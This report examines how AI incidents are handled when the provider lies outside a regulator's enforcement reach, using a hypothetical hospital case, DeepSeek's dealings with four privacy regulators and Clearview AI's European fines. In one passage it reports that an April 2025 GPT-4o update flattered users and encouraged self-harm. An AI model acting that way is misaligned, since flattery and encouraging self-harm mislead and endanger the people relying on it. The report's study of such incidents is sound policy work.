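# Incident response when an AI provider is beyond the reach of Western regulators

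## What responding to an AI incident involves, and what puts a provider out of reach

Incident response is what people do when a technical system causes or nearly causes harm. They notice the problem, tell those who need to know, stop the harm from spreading, look for the cause, repair the fault and compensate for the losses. Cybersecurity teams developed most of these routines, and AI researchers have borrowed them. With an AI model, much of the work falls to the provider, the company or person that develops the model and makes it available. But a provider in another country may not respond to foreign courts, regulators or journalists. It may also have published the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves, in which case it cannot withdraw the copies that other people already run.

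Suppose a hospital in Porto uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. The model comes from a company whose staff and bank accounts are all on another continent. One week the letters start leaving out the reduced dose of a blood thinner that patients with weak kidneys need. A pharmacist notices the omission in two letters and corrects them. A third patient takes the full dose at home and dies.

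The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work. The death is an AI incident under the definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It includes deliberate misuse and psychological harm. The two letters that the pharmacist caught are near misses, which Perset and Aranda class as "AI hazards" because no harm followed.

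A serious incident is one grave enough that a law requires someone to report it, and each jurisdiction sets its own threshold. One threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is met only if an incident kills or badly injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, serious harm to one person's health is enough. The death in Porto would meet the European threshold but fall far short of the Californian one.

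### The six steps, with and without control of the model

Someone first has to detect the fault. If the hospital uses a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's servers, the provider can keep logs and search them for the same omission in letters from other hospitals. A provider can also detect some harms that nobody outside the company could measure. For example, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues use the figure as an example of harm that is too small to notice in any one conversation. But the provider can miss harm that happens outside its systems. It may see the faulty letter and never learn that a patient died.

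With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the provider does not even have logs of its use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that developers can then no longer monitor use, spot patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. It suggests substitutes, such as watching the modified versions that people post in public, but concedes that these do not fully make up for the loss, so in Porto detection would depend on the pharmacist.

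The hospital then reports the incident to its health regulator and the provider, and the provider may owe a report to authorities as well. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 proposed criteria for the contents of such reports but gives no guidance on what to do afterwards. Gomez and colleagues point out that most reporting duties in the EU Act and SB 53 begin only once harm has occurred. The two letters that the pharmacist corrected would therefore probably never reach an authority under either law. If the hospital downloaded the model, the provider may not know that the hospital exists, and the provider has no list of other users to warn.

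Hosted and open models differ most in how far a provider can contain them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what the provider of a hosted model can do: block particular users, cap requests, filter outputs, remove a feature, prohibit high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. It excludes open models because these restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. When the paper was written, users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from one site alone, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

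A shutdown can do harm too if a hospital has come to depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want providers to agree fallback arrangements with customers in advance, and in one worked example they exempt emergency services from a sudden limit on use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes among the deployer's tasks quarantining the system, preserving evidence, falling back on manual work, reporting to the authorities and coordinating with the vendor. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the deployer similarly disables the affected application while the provider revokes access or rolls the model back to a safe version. Coordination fails when the vendor does not reply. A hospital that runs its own copy of the model can still switch that copy off, but neither it nor a customer of an unresponsive hosted service can stop other hospitals from using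 the model.

Downloaded weights make an incident easier to investigate. The hospital still has the exact version that failed, can feed it the same notes again, and can let outside researchers examine it. A hosted provider could replace the faulty version overnight and keep the only record of it on servers abroad. Investigators still can't learn everything from the weights, since most open-weight releases come without the training data. Other firms may also have changed the model before the hospital got it. A Portuguese software company, for example, might have trained it further on local medical letters before selling it to the hospital. Such further training, or fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, as Tse and colleagues note. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified several times in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder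 to say who should account for the harm.

Distributing a fix for a hosted model is simple, because the provider repairs the model once and every customer gets the repair. A corrected open-weight model helps only the people who install it. A busy hospital may not find time to do so, and a criminal who deliberately removed the safeguards has no reason to.

Compensation depends less on where the model runs than on who has money within a court's reach. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him a false refund policy. The case is one of 9,705 media-reported entries in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the responses to AI incidents. The family in Porto would probably sue the hospital because a local court can reach it, but it is much less certain that the hospital could then recover the money from the provider. Tse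 and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone has modified an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### The power to make law, to judge and to compel

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the powers to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce (*International cyber-jurisdiction*, a comparative legal study). The EU can prescribe rules for any provider whose model people use in Portugal. A Portuguese court can adjudicate the family's claim and, if the provider does not appear, give a default judgment against it. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to make the provider pay, hand over its logs or change its model, usually stops at the border.

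The classic statement of the rule comes from *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), which concerned Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that, unless a rule of international law permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state", but that its own courts may judge things that happened abroad. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) applied this distinction to the early internet. He wrote that Tobago could pass a law that purported to bind the whole world, but its effect would depend on Tobago's ability to enforce it. A state can generally enforce its law against people who are present or have assets on its territory, people it can extradite, and people against whom a foreign court will enforce its default judgment.

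The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applies to many companies with no presence in Europe, but in practice European regulators can do little to enforce it against them. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), a legal study for the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, concludes that a European regulator cannot use its investigative powers in another country without that country's consent. Most countries also refuse to enforce each other's penalties unless a treaty obliges them to. Kastlová judges that a GDPR fine against a company with no European assets would very probably be unenforceable in the United States.

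American courts are more likely to enforce a foreign award of compensation to victims than a foreign fine. They consider whether a judgment compensates someone or punishes the defendant, and refuse it on that ground only if it punishes. An Arizona court once even recognised a foreign regulator's claim for the costs of its investigation. Kastlová therefore suggests that European regulators who cannot collect a fine consider directing the people affected to sue for damages themselves.

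How far the power to make law extends is also in some doubt. Goldsmith held that a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. Kastlová objects that the GDPR applies to companies that target people in Europe, whether or not the effects are substantial, and she calls its legality under international law "questionable at best". In practice, a foreign court may find the claim of jurisdiction excessive and decline to help. A death in Porto is a substantial effect under any interpretation, so a case about a serious AI incident would have a stronger basis for jurisdiction than many privacy complaints.

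### Where leverage comes from

A state's leverage over a foreign provider comes from what the provider has, or needs, inside the state's borders. Assets give the most direct leverage, because officials can seize them under local law, but staff also help, because a court can summon them. EU law tries to create leverage by requiring many foreign companies to appoint a local representative, a person or firm inside the EU that deals with the authorities. Like the rest of the law, this requirement is hard to enforce against a company with no presence there. The Dutch privacy regulator fined Locatefamily.com, which Kastlová describes as a US-based company, €525,000 for not appointing a representative, and then faced the question of how to collect the fine.

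A regulator also has more leverage over a provider with paying customers in its country. A provider that sells subscriptions in Portugal has revenue to lose if Portugal bans its service, while one that gives its weights away has little. Most providers also reach their users through intermediaries such as app stores, model hubs, cloud hosts, search engines and payment firms, which regulators may be able to act against instead. In 2017, for example, Canada's Supreme Court upheld orders for Google to remove a website from its search results (Internet Society, 2018). Goldsmith had foreseen this route, noting that a law indirectly affects people abroad who depend on service providers within its reach.

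Pressure on intermediaries works best for containment. An app store can remove an app within hours, but it cannot supply the provider's logs or explain why the dose vanished from the letters. For that, investigators need the cooperation of the provider or its home regulator, the authority in the country where the provider has its staff and assets. Kastlová thinks local authorities are usually best placed to help, within the limits of their powers. Their help is mostly voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission, which handles much of American privacy enforcement, has signed memoranda on mutual assistance with the Dutch and Irish regulators, but these are not binding and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit. Little seems to have changed since. *Unlocking Global Data Protection*, a summary of the Board's February 2026 report by the vendor Captain Compliance, says cooperation beyond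 Europe still relies heavily on informal tools.

### Four ways of failing to respond

Popchanovska and colleagues group denial, silence, long delay and the concealment of known harm into a single category. It accounts for only 288 of roughly 24,000 labels in their data, or about 1%. This is probably an undercount, because they used one news article per entry and a provider's silence is rarely reported. Responders also benefit from separating these cases, since each calls for a different next step.

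Some providers deny that the law applies to them, as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did to Italy's privacy regulator in 2025. In such cases the authorities at least know who the provider is. They can rule on jurisdiction without the provider's agreement and then use whatever leverage they have at home.

Selective answers are harder to deal with. A provider may reply to a large regulator and ignore a small one, or disclose an incident months late and leave out the logs. The company might write to the hospital in Porto that it had fixed the problem, without showing what the problem was or how many other hospitals had it. Such a provider appears responsive, and investigators may take a long time to establish that it is not.

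A lawsuit normally cannot proceed without service of process, the formal delivery of court papers to the defendant, so a provider that hides its identity blocks the case at the start. Payment firms and web hosts then become the main targets, partly because they can cut off the service and their records may show who runs it.

Finally, a provider may answer every question and still be unable to stop the harm, because it has published the weights. Z.AI has tried to deal with this before release by letting vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opening access through its own servers, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.AI, accept that if a published model later proves too dangerous, the response has to come from the hosting platforms and deployers. The developer can still help by explaining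 how it trained the model, publishing a corrected version and warning the public.

Whether a provider is out of reach also depends on who is trying to act against it. An American company with no European assets may be beyond the reach of the Dutch privacy regulator but within the power of the Federal Trade Commission. Chinese authorities can compel a Chinese provider that ignores letters from Portuguese authorities, and a subsidiary in Dublin would bring either company within the reach of Irish courts. People in the same city can differ as much as states in what they can do. The hospital in Porto may have a contract with the provider and can stop paying, and the family can sue for damages. A journalist has no power to compel the provider and has to rely on it caring about public opinion.

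## DeepSeek and the privacy regulators of Italy, Greece, Germany and South Korea

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, is based in Hangzhou, China. In late January 2025, its free chatbot passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Within days, privacy regulators in Europe and Asia were writing to the company, which had no official presence in their countries. DeepSeek kept people's questions and uploaded files on servers in China, and its privacy policy explained little about who else received them. According to Christakis's article *DeepSeek and the China data question*, the security firm Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, containing over a million lines of chat histories and access keys. Misuse of personal data breaches a legal right, so it can count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition even if it causes no further harm.

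Italy, South Korea, Greece and the German state of Berlin all took action against DeepSeek over its chatbot in the first half of 2025. Many of their complaints overlapped, but DeepSeek cooperated fully with one authority and refused outright to cooperate with another. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a legal study by Christakis and Raj (January 2026), gives the fullest account.

### Italy bans the service in two days

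Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, moved first. After a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, it wrote on 28 January 2025 to the two companies behind the chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. The Garante's press release *IA* lists its main questions: which personal data the companies collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. The Garante also asked what data DeepSeek had used to train its model and whether that included personal data scraped from websites. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, and replied on 29 January.

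According to the Garante's subsequent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante called this reply wholly insufficient in its press release on the ban, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside it. When the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked in Italy and people with existing accounts could log in. DeepSeek was restricting new registrations, but it blamed cyberattacks. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering a service to people in Italy.

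The same day, Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered a "definitive limitation" on the processing of data about people in Italy, which in practice forbids DeepSeek to serve them. According to the order, DeepSeek had failed to cooperate with the regulator, to explain in Italian what it did with data, to give a legal ground for each use, to secure the data it kept in China and to name a representative in the EU. The Garante issued the order under an urgent procedure before finishing its investigation, and warned that disobeying the order could bring fines and a criminal penalty.

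The Garante asserted jurisdiction and ruled within two days, but it addressed its ban only to the two Chinese companies. It did not tell Italian internet providers to block the website, so whether existing users lost access depended on DeepSeek. The clearest containment measure was the removal of the app from Italian app stores, which DeepSeek had chosen to do before the ban.

The Garante had banned ChatGPT in much the same way in March 2023. OpenAI rewrote its privacy notices and let users opt out of training, and the Garante lifted that ban within weeks. The ban on DeepSeek was still in force in January 2026.

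Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, the AGCM, had more success. It investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that the chatbot may produce false information. By early January 2026, DeepSeek had made binding commitments and the AGCM had closed the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Within the previous year, DeepSeek had told another Italian regulator that it was not in the Italian market. It may have agreed to the AGCM's case partly because adding warnings is much easier than moving all its users' data.

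### South Korea gets an investigation and a repair

DeepSeek opened its service to South Koreans on 15 January 2025 with privacy documents only in Chinese and English. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed its questions on 31 January because DeepSeek had no registered representative in the country. This time DeepSeek did not dispute that the law applied. By mid-February it had admitted launching worldwide without taking Korean privacy law into account, and on 15 February it withdrew its app from Korean stores at the PIPC's request.

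People who had already installed the app could keep using it, so at first the Korean pause did no more to contain the incident than the Italian one. But DeepSeek kept answering the regulator's questions while downloads were suspended. By the end of February it had named a local representative. On 17 March it let users opt out of having their questions used for model training, and on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean.

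The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent personal information to several companies in China and the United States without asking or telling users. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company in the ByteDance group, received details of users' devices and the full text of what they typed. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the interface. The PIPC considered sending the text unnecessary, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so on 10 April. The PIPC also found that DeepSeek's terms excluded children under 14, but its sign-up process did nothing to keep them out. DeepSeek added an age check and fixed several security flaws during the inspection.

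An investigation can also clear up false alarms when the provider cooperates. DeepSeek's original policy said it collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which could identify people by how they type. The US state of Oregon cited this clause in February when it blocked DeepSeek on state systems. DeepSeek told the Korean investigators that it had drafted the clause before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. Outsiders could not have learned this from the policy, although the explanation still rests largely on DeepSeek's word.

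The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the data it had already passed on, find a proper legal basis for sending any more abroad, and erase anything it held about children under 14. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which made them binding under Korean law. The company had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up inspections a year. The service returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension.

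Of the four authorities, South Korea's PIPC came closest to a complete incident response. It found out what had happened, stopped the worst of it and secured repairs with set dates. The weakest part of its response is probably the deletion of data that other companies had already received, because the PIPC can hardly verify this from Seoul if those companies keep their servers in China.

### Greece obtains a representative

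Under Article 27 of the GDPR, a foreign company's representative in the EU has to deal with users as well as with the authorities. Luxembourg's privacy regulator warned in February 2025 that, without a representative, people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to use their rights against DeepSeek. Italy had listed the missing representative among DeepSeek's breaches, and the German authorities were looking into it too. The AI Act also requires some AI developers to appoint a representative in the EU.

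The Greek authority got DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. Homo Digitalis, a civil society group, asked the authority to investigate on 30 January, and it opened a case a week later. On 21 May it issued an interim ruling ordering DeepSeek to name a representative. DeepSeek reported on 28 May that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep, a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

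Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from enforcing duties that a company has either met or not met than from broad inquiries into how it handles data. The Greek ruling supports their conclusion, though it required little of DeepSeek, which could comply by hiring a firm that represents foreign companies, without changing its chatbot or moving any data.

Prighter gave European regulators an address to write to, but it does not run the service or own DeepSeek's assets, and a month later the Berlin regulator still described DeepSeek as having no establishment in the EU. Having no establishment also affects who handles the case. A company with its main European office in Dublin, for example, deals mostly with the Irish regulator, but one with no European office can face every national regulator at once. Investigations or inquiries followed in 13 European jurisdictions,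 by Christakis's count. On 12 February 2025 the European Data Protection Board had widened its ChatGPT task force so that it could coordinate cases about other AI services.

Several regulators also warned the public directly. Poland's advised "extreme caution", and Lithuania's suggested that people avoid the app or keep sensitive information out of it. The head of the Dutch authority pointed out that anyone who uploads other people's details may be sending them to China without their knowledge. A regulator can issue such a warning without the provider's cooperation, but it only works if users hear about it and act to protect themselves.

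### Berlin asks the app stores

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, Meike Kamp, wrote to DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 and gave it three options: stop sending German users' data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there, or remove the app from German app stores. DeepSeek refused. A fine would ordinarily have come next, but Kamp decided against one because she could not have enforced it in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore (2025).

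Instead, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) turned to intermediaries, reporting the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June. She acted in coordination with three other German states under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*, blocking an app over a GDPR breach would be new.

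Article 16 of the DSA obliges platforms that host other people's content to let anyone report material they consider illegal, and to examine each report and decide what to do. A platform is normally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and leaves it up, which gives it a reason to take reports seriously. Berlin's regulator could hope that Apple and Google would remove the app to avoid this legal risk, so that no one would need to collect a fine in Hangzhou.

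The plan was weak because a notice is only a report, even when a public authority sends it. Apple and Google had to consider Berlin's notice but were free to reject it. The liability rule also gave Berlin limited help. Under Article 16, a notice establishes that a platform knows of illegal content only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A platform can easily do this with a video of a crime, but Berlin considered the DeepSeek app unlawful because of what happened to data after it left the user's phone. To judge that, a platform would have to study both the GDPR and Chinese surveillance law.

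By August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually declined to remove it. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, sets out what her office planned at the end of 2025. The office would first complain through the stores' own complaint systems under Article 20 of the DSA. If that failed, it could go to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21. Such a body cannot impose a binding solution, so Apple and Google could refuse again.

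In Canada, a court ordered Google to remove a website from its search results. The Berlin case suggests that having an intermediary within easy reach of the law does not help much unless someone with the power to order it to act does so. The Federal Network Agency is responsible for enforcing the DSA in Germany, and the Berlin regulator had informed it before sending the notices.

Some lawyers think regulators should not use notices this way at all. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that the practice could turn app stores into "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes. It could also split the EU's single market, because stores might treat an app as illegal in one country and acceptable in another based on non-binding notices.

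Another objection is that Berlin's notice relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, Article 46, which belongs to a chapter on transferring personal data out of the EU. An organisation may transfer data to a country if the EU has formally recognised that country's protection as adequate, or if the organisation adds safeguards that give equivalent protection. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, and Berlin found that DeepSeek had not shown it had equivalent safeguards, since Chinese authorities have wide access to company data and users have no effective way to challenge them.

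Christakis argues that there may have been no transfer in the legal sense. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, a transfer requires an exporter subject to the GDPR who sends the data to a separate importer in another country. A user in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek sends it directly to the company in China, but is not an exporter. The guidelines give almost exactly this case as their first example and conclude that the GDPR's transfer chapter does not apply.

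The objection is strong for DeepSeek's own servers, but it may not defeat the whole notice. Berlin's regulator also accused DeepSeek of passing data to other Chinese companies that process it on DeepSeek's behalf. Because DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR when it serves Europeans, it could be the exporter in that second step, and the processor could be the importer. The Korean findings about Volcano Engine show that such sharing had taken place, at least with Korean users' data. DeepSeek's privacy policy describes storage in China as either direct collection or "a transfer that we or a third-party make". Christakis accepts that some transfers may occur, but thinks they are weak grounds for a case that is mostly about direct collection.

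He does not think DeepSeek was complying with the law. It still needed a legal basis for using the data, clear information for users, adequate security and a representative. The Garante had relied on these duties and treated storage in China as a security problem under Article 32. Berlin could have based its notice mainly on the same duties. Apple and Google could still have refused, but they would have had one fewer legal argument for doing so.

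### Why South Korea got further than Europe

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the contrast, beginning with leverage. The PIPC has a record of tough enforcement. In a case about the payment service Kakao Pay, it ordered the destruction of AI models built on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy that any developer would fear. But its willingness to order such a remedy doesn't mean it could have enforced one against DeepSeek, which had no registered representative in South Korea when it began to cooperate. The PIPC would probably have had as much trouble as Berlin in collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek could also have refused the February request to suspend downloads, as it later refused a request from Berlin.

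South Korea requires a foreign company with a business unit in the country to make that unit its representative, while the GDPR lets a company hire an outside firm such as Prighter. The Korean rule is better designed for accountability, since a company's own branch has staff, and perhaps assets, within the regulator's reach. But it explains little about DeepSeek, because by the time South Korea strengthened the rule in April 2025, DeepSeek had already named a representative, rewritten its policy and added the opt-out from training.

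They suggest that South Korea may have been worth more to DeepSeek than any single European country, and call this perhaps the most important explanation. It is plausible, but they give no figures on users or revenue to support it, and the chatbot was free. DeepSeek's conduct in Europe is mixed evidence. It left the Italian app stores at once, as a company might if the market hardly mattered to it, but then refused to leave the German ones.

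The regulators also asked for different things, which may matter as much as any of the other three factors. Greece wanted an appointment. South Korea wanted clearer documents, an opt-out, an age check and an end to some data sharing, but the changes that Christakis and Raj describe did not require DeepSeek to stop keeping data in China. Berlin wanted DeepSeek to stop sending data to China, prove that the data was as safe there as in the EU, or leave the German app stores. No company can prove that alone if the problem is the powers of the Chinese state. DeepSeek seems to have accepted the demands it could easily meet and refused those that would have meant losing the German market or building new infrastructure.

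The first exchange with Italy does not fit this pattern, because the Garante had only asked for information. Christakis and Raj's more charitable reading helps explain it. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when its app became popular. Its legal department was much smaller than OpenAI's, and regulators in about a dozen countries were writing to it at once. A small firm in that position might send Italy a hasty denial, concentrate on one or two regulators and leave the rest for later. This reading is less convincing by May, when DeepSeek was able to appoint a representative for the Greeks but turned Berlin down. Christakis and Raj suspect that DeepSeek's conduct fell somewhere between sensible prioritizing and cynical forum-shopping.

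Two weeks after the Italian ban, DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy, with legal grounds for its uses of data and a fuller list of users' rights. Christakis and Raj write that the European version still lacks the training opt-out that Koreans received. But Christakis, writing separately, quotes DeepSeek's current policy as giving EU users a right to opt out, so the contrast with South Korea may be smaller on this point than the study suggests. He adds that European regulators have not yet found a way to check whether DeepSeek honours that right.

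### Bans on government devices

While privacy regulators were writing to DeepSeek, many governments stopped their own staff from using it. The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use it "in any capacity". The Pentagon blocked it on its unclassified network from 28 January, after employees had been using the chatbot for about two days. NASA and several American states followed, as did Australia, Canada and Taiwan. Denmark's parliament banned it from work devices in March, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July. Several South Korean ministries had blocked it before the PIPC secured the pause in downloads. Most of these governments gave security reasons, chiefly that Chinese authorities might obtain whatever officials typed.

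A government can ban DeepSeek from its own phones and networks without having jurisdiction over the company, because it is acting as a deployer or as the employer of people who would otherwise use the tool. This makes such a ban the quickest form of containment in the episode. It is also the narrowest, since a citizen in Oregon or Prague could still download the app at home. A US bill to write the federal bans into law had not passed by January 2026.

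Nearly all these bans concerned the chatbot, but some went further. The University of Idaho, following US Department of Energy requirements, also forbade downloadable DeepSeek models on devices that the department owns. This is stricter than privacy alone requires, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and an organisation that runs a copy on its own servers sends nothing to China. India's technology minister proposed hosting the models on Indian servers for this reason. Open weights therefore let users run a model without relying on an unresponsive provider, which they could not do if the model were only hosted. They do not remove faults in the model itself, such as its tendency to help hackers.

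### What happened to DeepSeek's use

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation helped keep DeepSeek's share low in Europe and North America but did nothing to stop its growth elsewhere.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. In estimates published in January 2026, Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, about 25% in Iran, slightly less in Syria, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Microsoft also estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions.

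These numbers show where DeepSeek is popular, but they do not measure the effect of the regulators' actions. The 960% figure counts copies of models, while the Italian, Korean and German measures concerned the chatbot and its handling of data. Someone who downloads the weights to run them privately is, if anything, avoiding the problem that worried the Garante. DeepSeek was also little known abroad before R1, and a large percentage rise from a small base is weak evidence of whether the rise would have been larger without the bans.

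The country shares have other explanations, several of which Christakis and Raj give. The chatbot is free, which matters more in Ethiopia than in Germany. In some regions it comes preinstalled on Chinese phones, so users there don't need Apple's or Google's store. Sanctions and other restrictions block or limit American services in Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria. People in rich Western countries already had good alternatives when DeepSeek arrived. Its share is also low in the United States, where the federal government had banned it from many official devices but had not barred the public from using it. Microsoft sells competing AI services, so it is not a neutral judge of the market, although it is hard to see how bias alone could produce differences this large.

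Regulators may well have discouraged some Europeans from using DeepSeek. Estimating how many would require comparing the chatbot's monthly use in Italy, where the app left the app stores in January 2025, with its monthly use in Germany, where the app remained available.

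## Clearview AI's European fines and OpenAI's late notice to Australia

European privacy regulators have had even less cooperation from an American company, Clearview AI, than from DeepSeek. Clearview, based in New York, copies photos of faces from public web pages and converts each face into numbers that describe its features. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Clearview sells the service mainly to police forces and security agencies, although the Austrian privacy group noyb says Walmart and Bank of America have also used it. The company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos.

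Clearview's database includes people who have never heard of the company, so they cannot avoid it by deleting an app, as people who distrust DeepSeek can. In 2021 noyb, Privacy International and other groups complained to regulators in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the UK. Clearview replied that it "has never had any contracts with any EU customer", according to the IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. If so, it had no EU sales to lose. It has no establishment in the EU either, so regulators there had very little leverage.

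### Fines from five regulators

Austria's regulator found that Clearview had broken the law but did not fine it. The other four did, and the Netherlands followed in 2024. Italy's Garante, which later banned DeepSeek, also told Clearview to name a representative in the EU, according to *Facial recognition*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) summarises the Greek decision, and the Hellenic DPA's *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc* lists the accompanying orders. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, covers the British fine in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025) gives the exact sum.

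The French regulator, the CNIL, sent Clearview a report on its alleged violations in July 2022 and received no written reply (CNIL, 2022). It fined the company that October and gave it two months to show that it had stopped collecting data unlawfully. Clearview sent no proof, so the CNIL added a second penalty (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2023). In 2024, the Dutch regulator found that Clearview had also ignored two people who asked to see their data, according to the EDPB's summary of the case.

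| Regulator | Date of decision | Fine | Main orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data about people in Italy; name an EU representative | EDPB |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Enforcement notice over images of UK residents | ICO, Clifford Chance |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data about people in Greece and delete it; answer one complainant's request for access | EDPB, Hellenic DPA |
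| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data without a legal basis; delete it | EDPB |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for failing to comply with the October order | EDPB |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end continuing violations, with further penalties for disobedience | EDPB |

The penalties from EU countries add up to €95.7 million. The official notices of these decisions do not record whether Clearview paid, but they contain good evidence that it disobeyed. France received no proof of compliance. Italy ordered Clearview to name an EU representative in February 2022, and more than two years later the Dutch regulator found it still had none. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative within a week of the Greek ruling.

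The evidence on payment comes mostly from the press. Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, spoke about the case at a conference in 2025, and Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that the Italian fine was unpaid and the data still on Clearview's servers. French and Greek regulators had also not collected their fines by September 2024, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024). The official reason for the second French penalty was that Clearview had disobeyed the order, though SecurityWeek's *France Punishes Clearview AI For Failing To Pay Fine* presents it as a punishment for non-payment. Clearview is still contesting the British fine in court.

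### Clearview's case against British jurisdiction

Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, instead told reporters that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Clearview has argued its case in court only in Britain. It argues there that the GDPR does not cover a company that serves foreign security and law enforcement agencies and does no business in the UK, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*.

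The GDPR can cover a foreign company in two main ways. The first covers companies that offer a service to people in the EU, and the Garante had used it against DeepSeek for offering one in Italy. The second covers companies whose use of data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. The law excludes some activities, including those outside the scope of EU law. Britain kept almost the same rules when it left the EU.

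In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, ruled in Clearview's favour. 11KBW (2025), a London barristers' chambers, explains that the tribunal accepted the link to monitoring but placed Clearview's activities in the excluded category. The ICO therefore had no power to fine the company.

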